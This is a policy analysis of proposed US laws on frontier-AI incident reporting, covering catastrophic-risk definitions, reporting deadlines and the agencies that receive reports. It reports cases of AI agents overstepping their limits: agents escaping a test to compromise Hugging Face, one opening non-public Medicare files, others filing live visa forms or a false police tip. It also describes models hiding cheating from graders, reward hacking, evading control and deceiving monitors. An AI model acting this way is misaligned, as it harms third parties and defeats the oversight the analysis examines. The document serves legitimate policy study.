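Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would have large frontier developers report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security instead. Her office published a summary in December 2025, and she released updated draft text on March 18, 2026, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). The summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, describes duties similar to those in the FRONTIER Act. Developers would also write and follow protocols for managing catastrophic risk and publish transparency reports on their models. The summary does not give the schedule or contents of the regular reports to Homeland Security.

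Blackburn's proposal also covers harms that the FRONTIER Act leaves out. AI platforms would have to regularly assess how their algorithms, data practices and methods of keeping users engaged contribute to psychological, physical, financial and exploitative harm. Companies pursuing artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI able to match people at most intellectual work, would file yearly progress reports with a new Federal AI Safety Institute within NIST. Officials could learn from these reports that a company is approaching a major advance, even if the company considers it safe. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would recommend updates to the frontier reporting rules each year.

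### The definition of catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk determines much of what developers must assess and report under the FRONTIER Act. A risk meets it only if all of these conditions hold:

- The potential harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, a frontier model does one of three things. It gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.
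- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm, and the risk is "foreseeable and material."

The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and from a model's combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property can be intangible, so a cyberattack that destroyed data worth $2 billion could qualify. The bill excludes lost equity value, so a $2 billion fall in a company's market value could not qualify.

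The bill sets no probability at which a risk becomes material. If a company estimates a 0.1 percent chance that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is ten deaths, but the attack still exceeds the 50-person threshold because that threshold applies to the size of the possible disaster. The company would have to decide whether a 0.1 percent chance is material, and another company could reasonably decide differently.

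Anthropic has pitched lawmakers a draft bill with the same figures for deaths, injuries and financial damage, Politico reported in October. The bill would use them to determine when the government could block a model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Unlike the other proposal, the bill doesn't cover chemical or nuclear weapons, or theft or extortion by an unsupervised model.

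### Hard cases

If 2,000 unconnected users each ran an AI agent that extorted $1 million from a different company without human oversight, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold. If one agent ran all 2,000 schemes as a coordinated campaign, a regulator could argue that the campaign was a single incident, but the bill does not define the term. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill would let the government see a great deal but act only on large events. Three of the bill's four types of reportable incident require no harm, so officials might learn of some smaller failures anyway. The threshold keeps reports from filling up with ordinary crime, which other laws address. But a model that makes small frauds cheap can cause enormous total losses, and a developer could leave that danger out of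 its assessments.

If a model repeats a textbook chapter that anyone can find in a library, the information is publicly accessible and the exclusion applies. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a model combines facts from 40 papers into a working procedure or explains why a user's experiment failed. Each fact may be public even though the finished advice is not available anywhere "in a substantially similar form." On the most natural reading, that advice could still create a catastrophic risk. This reading is sensible because attackers often lack expert guidance.

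The drafting is weaker where two AI models offer the same help. The exclusion for public information does not count information from other foundation models, so a developer could not use it by pointing to a rival's chatbot. But the separate condition on weapons assistance covers only help "that is not publicly available" and does not say that help from other models should be disregarded. A developer could therefore argue that its model's help is publicly available because anyone can get it from a free model. Congress should use the same wording in both places so that developers cannot cite one dangerous model to excuse another.

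The exclusion for lawful federal activity would apply if the military used a model in an authorized cyber operation. The developer would still have to assess the model's hacking ability, because a criminal who obtained the model could use it too. It is less clear whether the exclusion would apply if the model evaded its military operators and damaged a civilian network. The developer could attribute the damage to a lawful operation, while a regulator could attribute it to the loss of control. The exclusion covers only the federal government, not state police or allied governments.

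A model that only speeds up AI research poses the largest problem. Helping engineers design a better model is not weapons assistance, an attack or an escape, so on a narrow reading of the bill it presents no catastrophic risk, even if the better model turns out to be dangerous. But the bill refers to the developer's use of "a frontier model" and then to an incident involving "a frontier model," without stating that these must be the same one. On this broader reading, a company's use of one model to build another could count as materially contributing to a disaster in which the second model escapes control. The company could still avoid reporting the risk by arguing that nobody could have foreseen it.

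Other proposals deal with AI research directly. A June 2026 amendment on file with the House Rules Committee lists AI that autonomously improves AI, or substantially helps improve it, where this creates a reasonable risk of other listed harms. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act would add both disclosure and audits for this kind of research. She released a summary on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast noted a week later that the bill text was not yet out.

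### Redactions and false statements

Before publishing a framework or transparency report, a company could remove material to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms," public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It would have to describe the nature of each redaction in the published version and justify it. It would also have to keep the removed information for at least five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

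The ground for redacting risk-prevention mechanisms is very broad, because a framework's main purpose is to explain how a company prevents catastrophes. A company has good reason to hide the exact wording of a filter that blocks weapons questions, because attackers could use that wording to evade it. It has much less reason to hide whether the filter exists or how often it fails. The Under Secretary could set standards for justifying redactions, but section 4 gives outsiders no procedure for challenging a redaction.

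The bill prohibits a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression about any subject that a transparency report must cover. The ban would cover a report that was accurate sentence by sentence but misleading as a whole. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that reported a low score and later found a fault in its test would not have violated the ban, because it did not know the score was wrong. But Section 4 would not require it to correct the published report unless it modified the model enough to need a new report.

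The civil ban on misleading statements covers neither frameworks nor internal-use summaries. The omission matters less for frameworks, because a company that published rules and ignored them would violate its duty to comply with them. For the summaries, the government could rely on an existing federal statute that makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully lie to a federal agency about a material fact. But that statute requires a criminal prosecution, and there is no obvious reason for the civil ban to cover the public report but not the summaries sent to the agency.

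### Can the government rely on reports that developers write?

The argument for relying on developers' own reports has three premises:

1. Developers know more about their models than the government does.
2. A legal duty to report, backed by penalties, gets developers to disclose what they know about catastrophic risk.
3. Officials can tell from these disclosures which models are dangerous and whether the safeguards are adequate.

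If these premises are true, reports give the government information that it needs and could not easily collect itself. Developers have better access to their models because they hold the weights, training records and test results, but it is less certain how well they understand them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that models are becoming harder to oversee as they become more powerful, and that "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." Developers may still know more than officials do, but their reports will leave out any dangers they have missed.

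A more serious objection is that developers choose their own thresholds and tests. Two companies could run the same experiment, in which untrained volunteers attempt a laboratory task relevant to biological weapons, and both find that 10 percent succeed with an internet search and 30 percent with the company's model. If one company's threshold is a doubling of the success rate, it would report a dangerous capability, while the other, with a threshold of a 50 percent success rate, would report that its model is below the threshold. Both reports would be true, but an official who read only their conclusions would think that one model was much safer.

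Companies could also be selective about which tests they report. The transparency report must include assessments a company conducts under its framework, so an alarming result from an informal experiment might not appear. Leaving it out could violate the ban on conveying a false impression, but the government would have to learn of the experiment and prove that the company knowingly misled readers.

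To address this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation within 180 days of enactment and to review them every year. The rules must address every item a framework must contain, including thresholds and assessments. They could require both companies in the example to use the same threshold, or to publish the two success rates so readers could judge for themselves. Companies that already qualified as large would have about six months between the deadline for these rules and the deadline for their first frameworks.

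This could largely solve the problem of selective thresholds, but only if good tests exist for the rules to require, and for several of the dangers they may not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a different proposal for a federal framework. It found that the proposal's severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports depended on methods that do not yet exist, including ways to measure loss of control and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Until researchers develop these methods, the Under Secretary could require companies to describe their tests in detail but could not make the results comparable.

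Section 4(a) also needs a sentence requiring frameworks to comply with the minimum requirements. According to the sponsors' summary on the U.S. House of Representatives site, frameworks must meet these requirements, but section 4(a) omits them from its list of what a framework must satisfy. Because the fines in section 4 apply to violations of that section, a company could argue that it owes no fine for a framework that satisfies the list but not the minimum requirements.

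Employees are often the only people outside management who know that a report is misleading. The June draft protected AI workers from retaliation if they reported violations of federal AI law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the new bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. An employee could report a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights, through the bill's confidential channel for the public. But a misleading transparency report is not a critical safety incident, and the Under Secretary would not have to review public submissions.

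## When an incident must be reported

An incident report covers something that has already gone wrong, such as a theft of model weights, whereas frameworks and transparency reports describe dangers that a developer has foreseen. The developer must send an incident report by a deadline.

No federal law yet sets a deadline for reporting dangerous AI behavior in general. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, published in September, lists narrower rules that can apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that finds alarming behavior in a test may not have to report it to anyone if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

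The White House has made a broader demand. Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and within days the group told developers that reporting incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report, found no mention of how officials would check compliance or what penalty a company would face. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." However, a task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one. Clayton's group is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), and its recommendations are due around February 2027. Two bills already describe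 what such a duty might look like.

### The FRONTIER Act's four triggers

The FRONTIER Act would require a frontier developer of any size to report a "critical safety incident." The text before the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out.
- **Harm:** a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
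- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the harm trigger requires an actual catastrophe. The deception trigger requires an increased risk of one, and a company would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if no harm followed.

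The bill does not define "loss of control." The phrase could cover only cases where a developer can no longer stop or correct a model, or it could cover any case where a model acts outside the limits the developer set, even if an engineer could switch it off a minute later. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses the phrase "evading control," which fits a brief escape. A court could read "loss of control" the same way, or infer from the different wording that Congress meant something else.

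A developer would have 72 hours to report to the Commerce Department after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The June discussion draft had allowed 15 days. Under the new wording, a company could not wait until it finished investigating. It could arguably miss the deadline even if its managers had the necessary facts but never concluded that an incident had occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have 24 hours from discovery to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction.

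The bill applies the 72-hour rule "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule. Someone could read this to mean that the most urgent incidents go only to the police, not to the Commerce Department. The sponsors probably meant to require both reports, and one added sentence would make that clear.

The report can be short. It must give the date of the incident, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company can amend the report later, and the Under Secretary could require more information by regulation. A late report could cost the company up to $1 million for each day of delay.

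### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran's bill, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a much longer list. It includes discoveries about what a model can do as well as events. The developer of a model that the Commerce Department had designated would have to report:

- behavior suggesting that the model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems
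- theft of weights, attempts at theft that had a credible prospect of success, and signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out
- an ability to materially help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up or automate AI research, where the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety
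- an ability to help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that would otherwise be beyond them
- some near misses
- anything else that the department adds by rule

The developer would have seven days to report one of these incidents from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that it has occurred. The department could shorten that period, and would have to require faster reports when serious harm is imminent or under way. Moran's bill would require more detail than the FRONTIER Act, including any suspected attacker and any safeguard that failed, but only what the company knows at the time. The company would have to send further reports as it learned more.

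The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the chairs of six committees about any reported incident that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Moran's announcement, published in the Gladewater Mirror, includes evidence that a model can improve itself among the incidents subject to this deadline, but under the bill's text such evidence would qualify only if it presented an imminent or ongoing risk.

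The bill gives the department 30 days to tell Congress about less urgent cases, but the cross-reference in that provision appears to point only to supplemental reports. Read literally, the bill sets no deadline for telling Congress about an ordinary first report.

### The cyber-incident law of 2022

Congress has already enacted a similar duty for cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, then postponed the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

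Compliance advice from Tech Jack Solutions describes both deadlines as "proposed," but the advice is undated, so CISA may have finished the rule since it was written. CNA left CIRCIA off its September list of disclosure duties, which is weak evidence that the rule was not yet in force.

The reporting duty in Moran's bill could face a similar delay because it would also depend on an agency rule, and agencies often miss their deadlines for such rules. No developer would have to report until the Commerce Department had designated its model. The FRONTIER Act's triggers are in the bill itself, so the department would only need to set up a reporting channel.

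CIRCIA also requires the victim of an attack to report it. That works poorly when the attacker is a developer's own model, because the victim may not know who is responsible. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that their document treats incidents in which the AI system is the source of the problem, not its target, as a separate type called a "control incident."

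### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face shows why it matters when a reporting deadline starts to run. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the company's research systems on June 27. Staff traced the activity to agents taking a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After another alert on July 5, staff found evidence that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of an internal service the agents used. They took the service offline and made repairs, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Agents got onto the public internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13.

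Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (OpenAI dates this contact to July 17, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to July 16.) After a further alert on July 19, the two companies compared evidence on July 20, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely source. It told the public on July 21.

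If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and the models had exceeded its compute threshold, the attack would have fallen far short of the harm trigger. It would plainly have qualified under the broad reading of "loss of control". Under the narrow reading, OpenAI could argue that it never lost the ability to control its models, because it stopped the tests soon after it understood what was happening. That argument is strained, since the agents attacked another company for three days without OpenAI's knowledge, but the bill's wording allows it.

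It is less clear whether the deception trigger applies. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to hide cheating from automated graders, but saw little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. The test measured hacking, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception would probably not apply. OpenAI could still dispute whether fooling a grader shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

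The attack fits Moran's list better, because the list includes attempts to gain unauthorized access to systems. His bill excludes behavior that arises solely from a test designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production deployment and the behavior does not indicate how the model would behave in production. OpenAI reported that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT, which might satisfy the last condition. But the exclusion should not apply, because the test was designed to elicit attacks on practice targets, not on a real company.

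The table shows when each report would have been due, including for the Medicare case discussed below.

| Event that starts the clock | FRONTIER Act (72 hours) | AI Incident Reporting Act (7 days) |
|---|---|---|
| July 5: evidence of a compromise inside OpenAI | July 8 | July 12 |
| July 20: OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | July 23 | July 27 |
| August: OpenAI learns of the Medicare access | Between August 4 and September 3 | Between August 8 and September 7 |

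If the reporting period started on July 20, the FRONTIER Act would have changed little, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident two days before the deadline. If it started on July 5, a report would have been due three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and officials might then have asked why the tests had already resumed.

The case for July 5 is fairly strong under the FRONTIER Act, because staff had evidence of the compromise and had already linked earlier activity to the agents. However, OpenAI maintains that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the agents' actions were, though it concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The bill does not specify whether facts known to an on-call engineer count as known to the company. Moran's wording is more favorable to the developer, which could argue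 that nobody there believed a reportable event had occurred.

Outside investigators have not settled this. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Both earlier alerts fall outside that period.

### The Medicare files

On June 18, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

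Opening the files would be reportable under the FRONTIER Act only as a loss of control, because it caused no catastrophic harm and involved no theft of weights or deception of the developer. It qualifies on the broad reading if the agent went beyond what OpenAI had authorized, but not on the narrow reading, because opening some files does not indicate that OpenAI could not stop the agent. Moran's bill would probably cover it as an attempt to gain unauthorized access, as long as the Commerce Department had designated the model.

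Even if OpenAI learned the relevant facts on the last day of August, both deadlines would have passed before September 10. But OpenAI could have met either deadline and still told Australia on September 10, because both bills require a report to the Commerce Department but set no deadline for telling the victim. This omission is serious because the owner of a compromised system can change its passwords and check what else an agent did there, so it needs the warning sooner than an official in Washington does. State breach laws already give individuals this kind of notice about their personal data.

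### Slow detection

At least 44 days passed between the Medicare access and its discovery. Shortening the reporting deadline from seven days to 72 hours would save four days, much less than the delay in discovery.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay of about two months. If a reporting deadline had run from detection, Anthropic could have met a seven-day limit, or perhaps even a 72-hour one, and the police would still not have heard from the company until autumn.

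A reporting deadline that runs from discovery does nothing to speed up detection, and it favors companies that do not look for incidents. A developer that keeps poor logs and reviews few of its tests will discover fewer incidents and file fewer reports. One solution is to run the deadline from when the developer should have known about the incident. That would penalize neglect, but officials would be judging with hindsight which of many alerts mattered. The June 27 alert, for example, looks ominous today, but the staff who handled it saw agents misusing a test environment.

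It would be better to keep the reporting deadline running from discovery and add a separate duty to monitor. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they identify incidents, and the Under Secretary could build on this requirement by setting minimum standards for logs and for how soon someone must review them. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA already recommend tamper-resistant logs and reconstructing what agents did, according to Hoefer. Standards set this way would not cover smaller developers, who do not need a framework.

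Both bills should also require companies to report when an incident happened and when they discovered it, so that officials could calculate how long each company takes to notice a problem. Of these two dates, the FRONTIER Act requires only the date of the incident, and Moran's bill expressly requires only the date of discovery.

### Too many reports

Better monitoring would produce more reports, perhaps too many to be useful. Since July, OpenAI has searched millions of past training and test runs for misbehavior. If a developer reviewed five million runs and one in 100,000 contained an attempt to get around a safeguard, it would find 50 incidents that might be reportable under Moran's bill. OpenAI says reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, occurs in all current frontier language models. Read literally, Moran's list would make much of this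 reportable, and officials who received hundreds of reports could miss an important one, much as OpenAI's staff did in June.

Supporters of broad reporting reply that minor events become informative in large numbers. Hoefer argues that a collection of reports can show which controls fail repeatedly and which alarming behaviors rarely lead to harm. This is a good reason to collect information about minor events, but not to require a separate report on each within days. Developers could instead report minor events in quarterly batches. Moran's bill directs the Commerce Department to minimize ambiguity, duplication and undue burden, so it would allow something close to this, though the seven-day limit would have to change.

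A definition of "loss of control" would also reduce the number of reports. Congress could adapt the one in the NIST, NSA and CISA document, which defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. This definition covers the attack on Hugging Face but not a model guessing at a test answer.

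The definition has a drawback for a reporting law because, as National Law Review notes, it treats actions induced by an attacker as instructed. These include actions caused by prompt injection, in which someone plants hidden commands in text that a model will read. If a criminal hijacked an agent and used it to disable a hospital's network, the incident would fall outside the definition, so Congress would need to cover hijacked agents separately.

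### Near misses

The FRONTIER Act does not generally require developers to report near misses. If thieves got past every safeguard on a model's weights except one password, the developer would not have to report the attempt, because nobody had gained access. Moran's bill would cover any such attempt that had a credible prospect of success.

Moran's bill also has a broader near-miss clause. A developer would have to report when a listed incident or harm was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but was avoided only because of something unrelated to the developer's safeguards. For example, the developer would have to report if a model gave a student complete instructions for a dangerous pathogen and harm was avoided only because the student had no wish to use them.

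Limiting the near-miss clause to cases where luck prevented the harm keeps the number of reports down, but it excludes some useful warnings. If an agent gets past four safeguards and the fifth stops it, the clause would not apply because the developer's own controls prevented the harm. Officials would still want to know that four safeguards had failed. The October guidance is broader, covering any event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, whatever prevented it. That suits a voluntary program better than a law with daily fines, since companies could dispute what was foreseeable.

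In an older proposal, *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked Congress for an entirely voluntary national hub where companies could report AI failures, security breaches and other hazards. A voluntary hub could accept reports of near misses without a precise legal definition, but the companies with the most to hide would report the least.

### Fear of liability

A candid incident report may reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies may respond by investigating less or putting less in writing. They may also run investigations through their lawyers, which can help keep the findings confidential. OpenAI's outside experts on the Hugging Face attack, including the security company CrowdStrike,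 worked in support of its outside counsel.

The FRONTIER Act does little to ease developers' fear that their incident reports will be used against them. Section 4 limits who may see a report but not how the government may use it. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, so a developer might send evidence to an official who could sue it.

Under Moran's bill, courts could not admit a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the information to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty, and anyone could sue using evidence obtained independently. The ban on using reports to regulate goes too far because, if several reports revealed the same weakness at one developer, officials could act against the immediate danger but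 might be unable to write a lasting rule that applied to that developer.

Moran's protection may not reach the documents that companies worry about most. It covers the report itself and material created "for the sole purpose" of preparing or submitting one. Engineers write most of their notes to find and fix the fault, so a plaintiff could still demand them. A broader privilege would encourage candor but would also make it harder for victims to prove what happened.

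The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report inadvertent violations through a confidential system that NASA runs, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. An AI law could similarly protect companies that promptly report near misses while leaving them liable for actual damage.

Penalties for failing to report also counteract the fear of liability. A report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and $60 million under Moran's bill. Hiding an incident is risky even without these penalties, because victims and outside researchers have uncovered some incidents themselves.

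The administration began to favor incentives in November, when task force officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. An unnamed official described the recommendation to Bloomberg, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Such a policy could restrain federal agencies, but it would not stop private lawsuits or state prosecutors. A company that reported in the eleventh month also could not be sure the protection would last until an investigation ended.

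## Which agency receives the reports

How candid a company is with the government depends partly on who will read its report. The pending bills and drafts would send reports to the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security or the Defense Department.

Receiving reports and testing models are separate jobs. The agency that receives reports needs staff who can judge them quickly, a safe place to keep them and a way to warn others. Testing requires access to the model, a lot of computing power and specialists who can try to make the model do harm. One agency can do both, but several proposals divide the work.

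| Proposal | Who receives companies' reports | Who tests or assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | CAISI | CAISI and licensed IVOs |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Private auditors and licensed IVOs |
| Blackburn's draft | Department of Homeland Security | Energy Department, plus a new institute in NIST |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA |
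| S. 5601 | Defense Department, from its own large suppliers | Nobody; the bill provides for reports and voluntary guidance |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Outside evaluators registered with the department |

### Commerce or Homeland Security

The June draft would have had CAISI receive the reports. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. It would also have let CAISI charge fees to large developers and IVOs, and pay technical experts more than the normal federal salary scale allows.

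The FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security receive the reports, and the text before the U.S. House of Representatives does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Secretary alone would appoint this official, without the Senate confirmation that the department's under secretaries for export controls and for standards need. The new Under Secretary could therefore take office without a public hearing.

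The bill also authorizes no funds and grants no special hiring powers. Large developers would pay fees, but these would cover only the cost of the developer register. The office would need other funding to hire people who can understand incident reports.

Under Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, Homeland Security would receive regular reports and incident reports, while the Energy Department would run a compulsory evaluation program, according to her office's summary. Homeland Security already has a large cyber-defense staff in CISA, and the Energy Department has the laboratories. But testers need to know what has gone wrong in practice, and the summary doesn't describe any exchange of reports between the two departments.

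### S. 5601 and the Pentagon's suppliers

Under S. 5601, the bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand, the Defense Department would receive its own reports from large AI suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the bill as a way to use the Pentagon's purchasing power before Congress agrees on rules for the whole industry.

According to The Vanguard USA (2026), a supplier must meet two conditions. It must hold or seek Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. It must also either have spent at least $1 billion, counting affiliates, on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, or use a model from a company that did.

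This last option extends the bill to contractors that build on other companies' models. Suppose a defense software company has a $120 million contract and runs its product on the assistant model made by Birch, the invented developer that spent $8 billion. The software company would be a covered contractor even though it has never trained a model. It might not know who at Birch can copy the weights, and would have to get that information from Birch.

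Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Defense would have to issue regulations on what contractors report. The information would include:

- how the company vets its staff, guards against insiders, controls access and secures its supply chain
- who has access to model weights and training
- known or suspected incidents of espionage, theft, sabotage or tampering
- cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted without prompting or otherwise behaved in a worrying way

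A company would submit this information with its bid for a contract. At least once every 90 days, it would have to certify that the information was still accurate and complete. Recertification stops a company from describing good security in its bid and letting that security lapse after it wins. It also discourages lying, because a knowingly false certification could expose the company to a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses and an employee who knows of the fraud sue on the government's behalf.

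Contractors would have 72 hours to notify the department of anything that presents an acute national security risk, such as a theft of model weights. Press accounts differ on a further seven-day deadline. Vincent says contractors would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying model behavior. The Vanguard USA, which cites the bill text, says the Secretary would have seven days after receiving a 72-hour notice to inform the Armed Services committees. Under that reading, the committees would learn of an acute risk within ten days of its discovery. Vincent's wording closely follows a release from Sen. Gillibrand's office about her earlier bill, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, so it may describe a duty that S. 5601 does not contain.

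Gillibrand's earlier bill defined contractors differently. The text on GovInfo covers companies that develop or provide a frontier model under a Pentagon contract, and it sets no minimum contract value.

A system based on contracts also depends on the Pentagon's relations with each company. In 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. In May 2026 it made agreements with eight technology companies but left out Anthropic. The two were in a dispute over the military's use of Anthropic's models. Under S. 5601, the Pentagon could lose security reports from a leading developer because of a disagreement unrelated to security.

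Parts of the proposal could become law through the annual defense bill. Banks has described language in that bill that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. A June amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) includes voluntary guidance for contractors on insider threats.

### After a company files

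The FRONTIER Act would require review of developers' incident reports and internal-use summaries, but it sets no deadline, and the Under Secretary would not have to reply. A company could report stolen model weights within 72 hours, and the report could then go unreviewed for weeks.

The rule limiting access to "personnel with a specific need to know the information" covers these confidential filings, but not expressly the unredacted frameworks and transparency reports that companies must also send. It omits them even though they contain whatever the companies considered too sensitive to publish.

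The bill does not require the Under Secretary to pass a report to the NSA, CISA or the FBI. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, those agencies would be best placed to trace the theft and warn other developers. The need-to-know rule probably allows sharing with them, since it does not limit "personnel" to the Commerce Department, but a cautious official could read it as prohibiting this. Congress should require the Under Secretary to forward such reports within a day.

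Sending copies to state attorneys general who opt in would let people who do not work for the Commerce Secretary read the reports. But the attorneys general would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, so the Under Secretary could arguably keep them out by not writing any. The regulations could require secure transmission to the states, but the need-to-know rule applies only to the Under Secretary. If 50 offices opted in, carelessness at any one of them could expose a report.

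Large developers would also have to join a register. Each would file its names, office addresses and three contacts, and would renew the filing every year, or sooner if a model changed owners. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the past five years, which could help officials spot foreign investors. For a publicly traded company, the threshold would be 50 percent. Securities law already requires most owners of more than 5 percent of a public company's shares to identify themselves.

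The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a complete filing, so registration is not a license. But a large developer that operated a frontier model without a current filing would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. The public list of registered companies would omit their contacts.

Congress would receive much less information. An anonymized summary of critical safety incidents would go to Congress and the president each year, with the first due by January 1, 2028. Lawmakers might not learn of an early January incident for almost a year, whereas under S. 5601 two committees would learn of it within days. Because there are so few frontier developers, anonymity would be hard to keep unless the summary contained very little detail. If it listed only totals, for example six incidents including two thefts of model weights, Congress would learn almost nothing about what to fix.

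Lau and colleagues reported that a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to investigate incidents quickly through its members' informal contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. These contacts may help in a crisis, but they don't give lawmakers a right to see reports.

### Employees, the public and information requests

If a developer's employee reported an incident, the FRONTIER Act would treat the report as a submission from the public. The Under Secretary would not have to review public submissions, so a detailed warning from an engineer could go unread.

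The state opt-in also covers reports from the public, so several offices could receive the engineer's warning. If only five people knew about an incident, the details alone might reveal who wrote the report. The June draft protected whistleblowers with remedies that included reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs, but the FRONTIER Act has no such protection.

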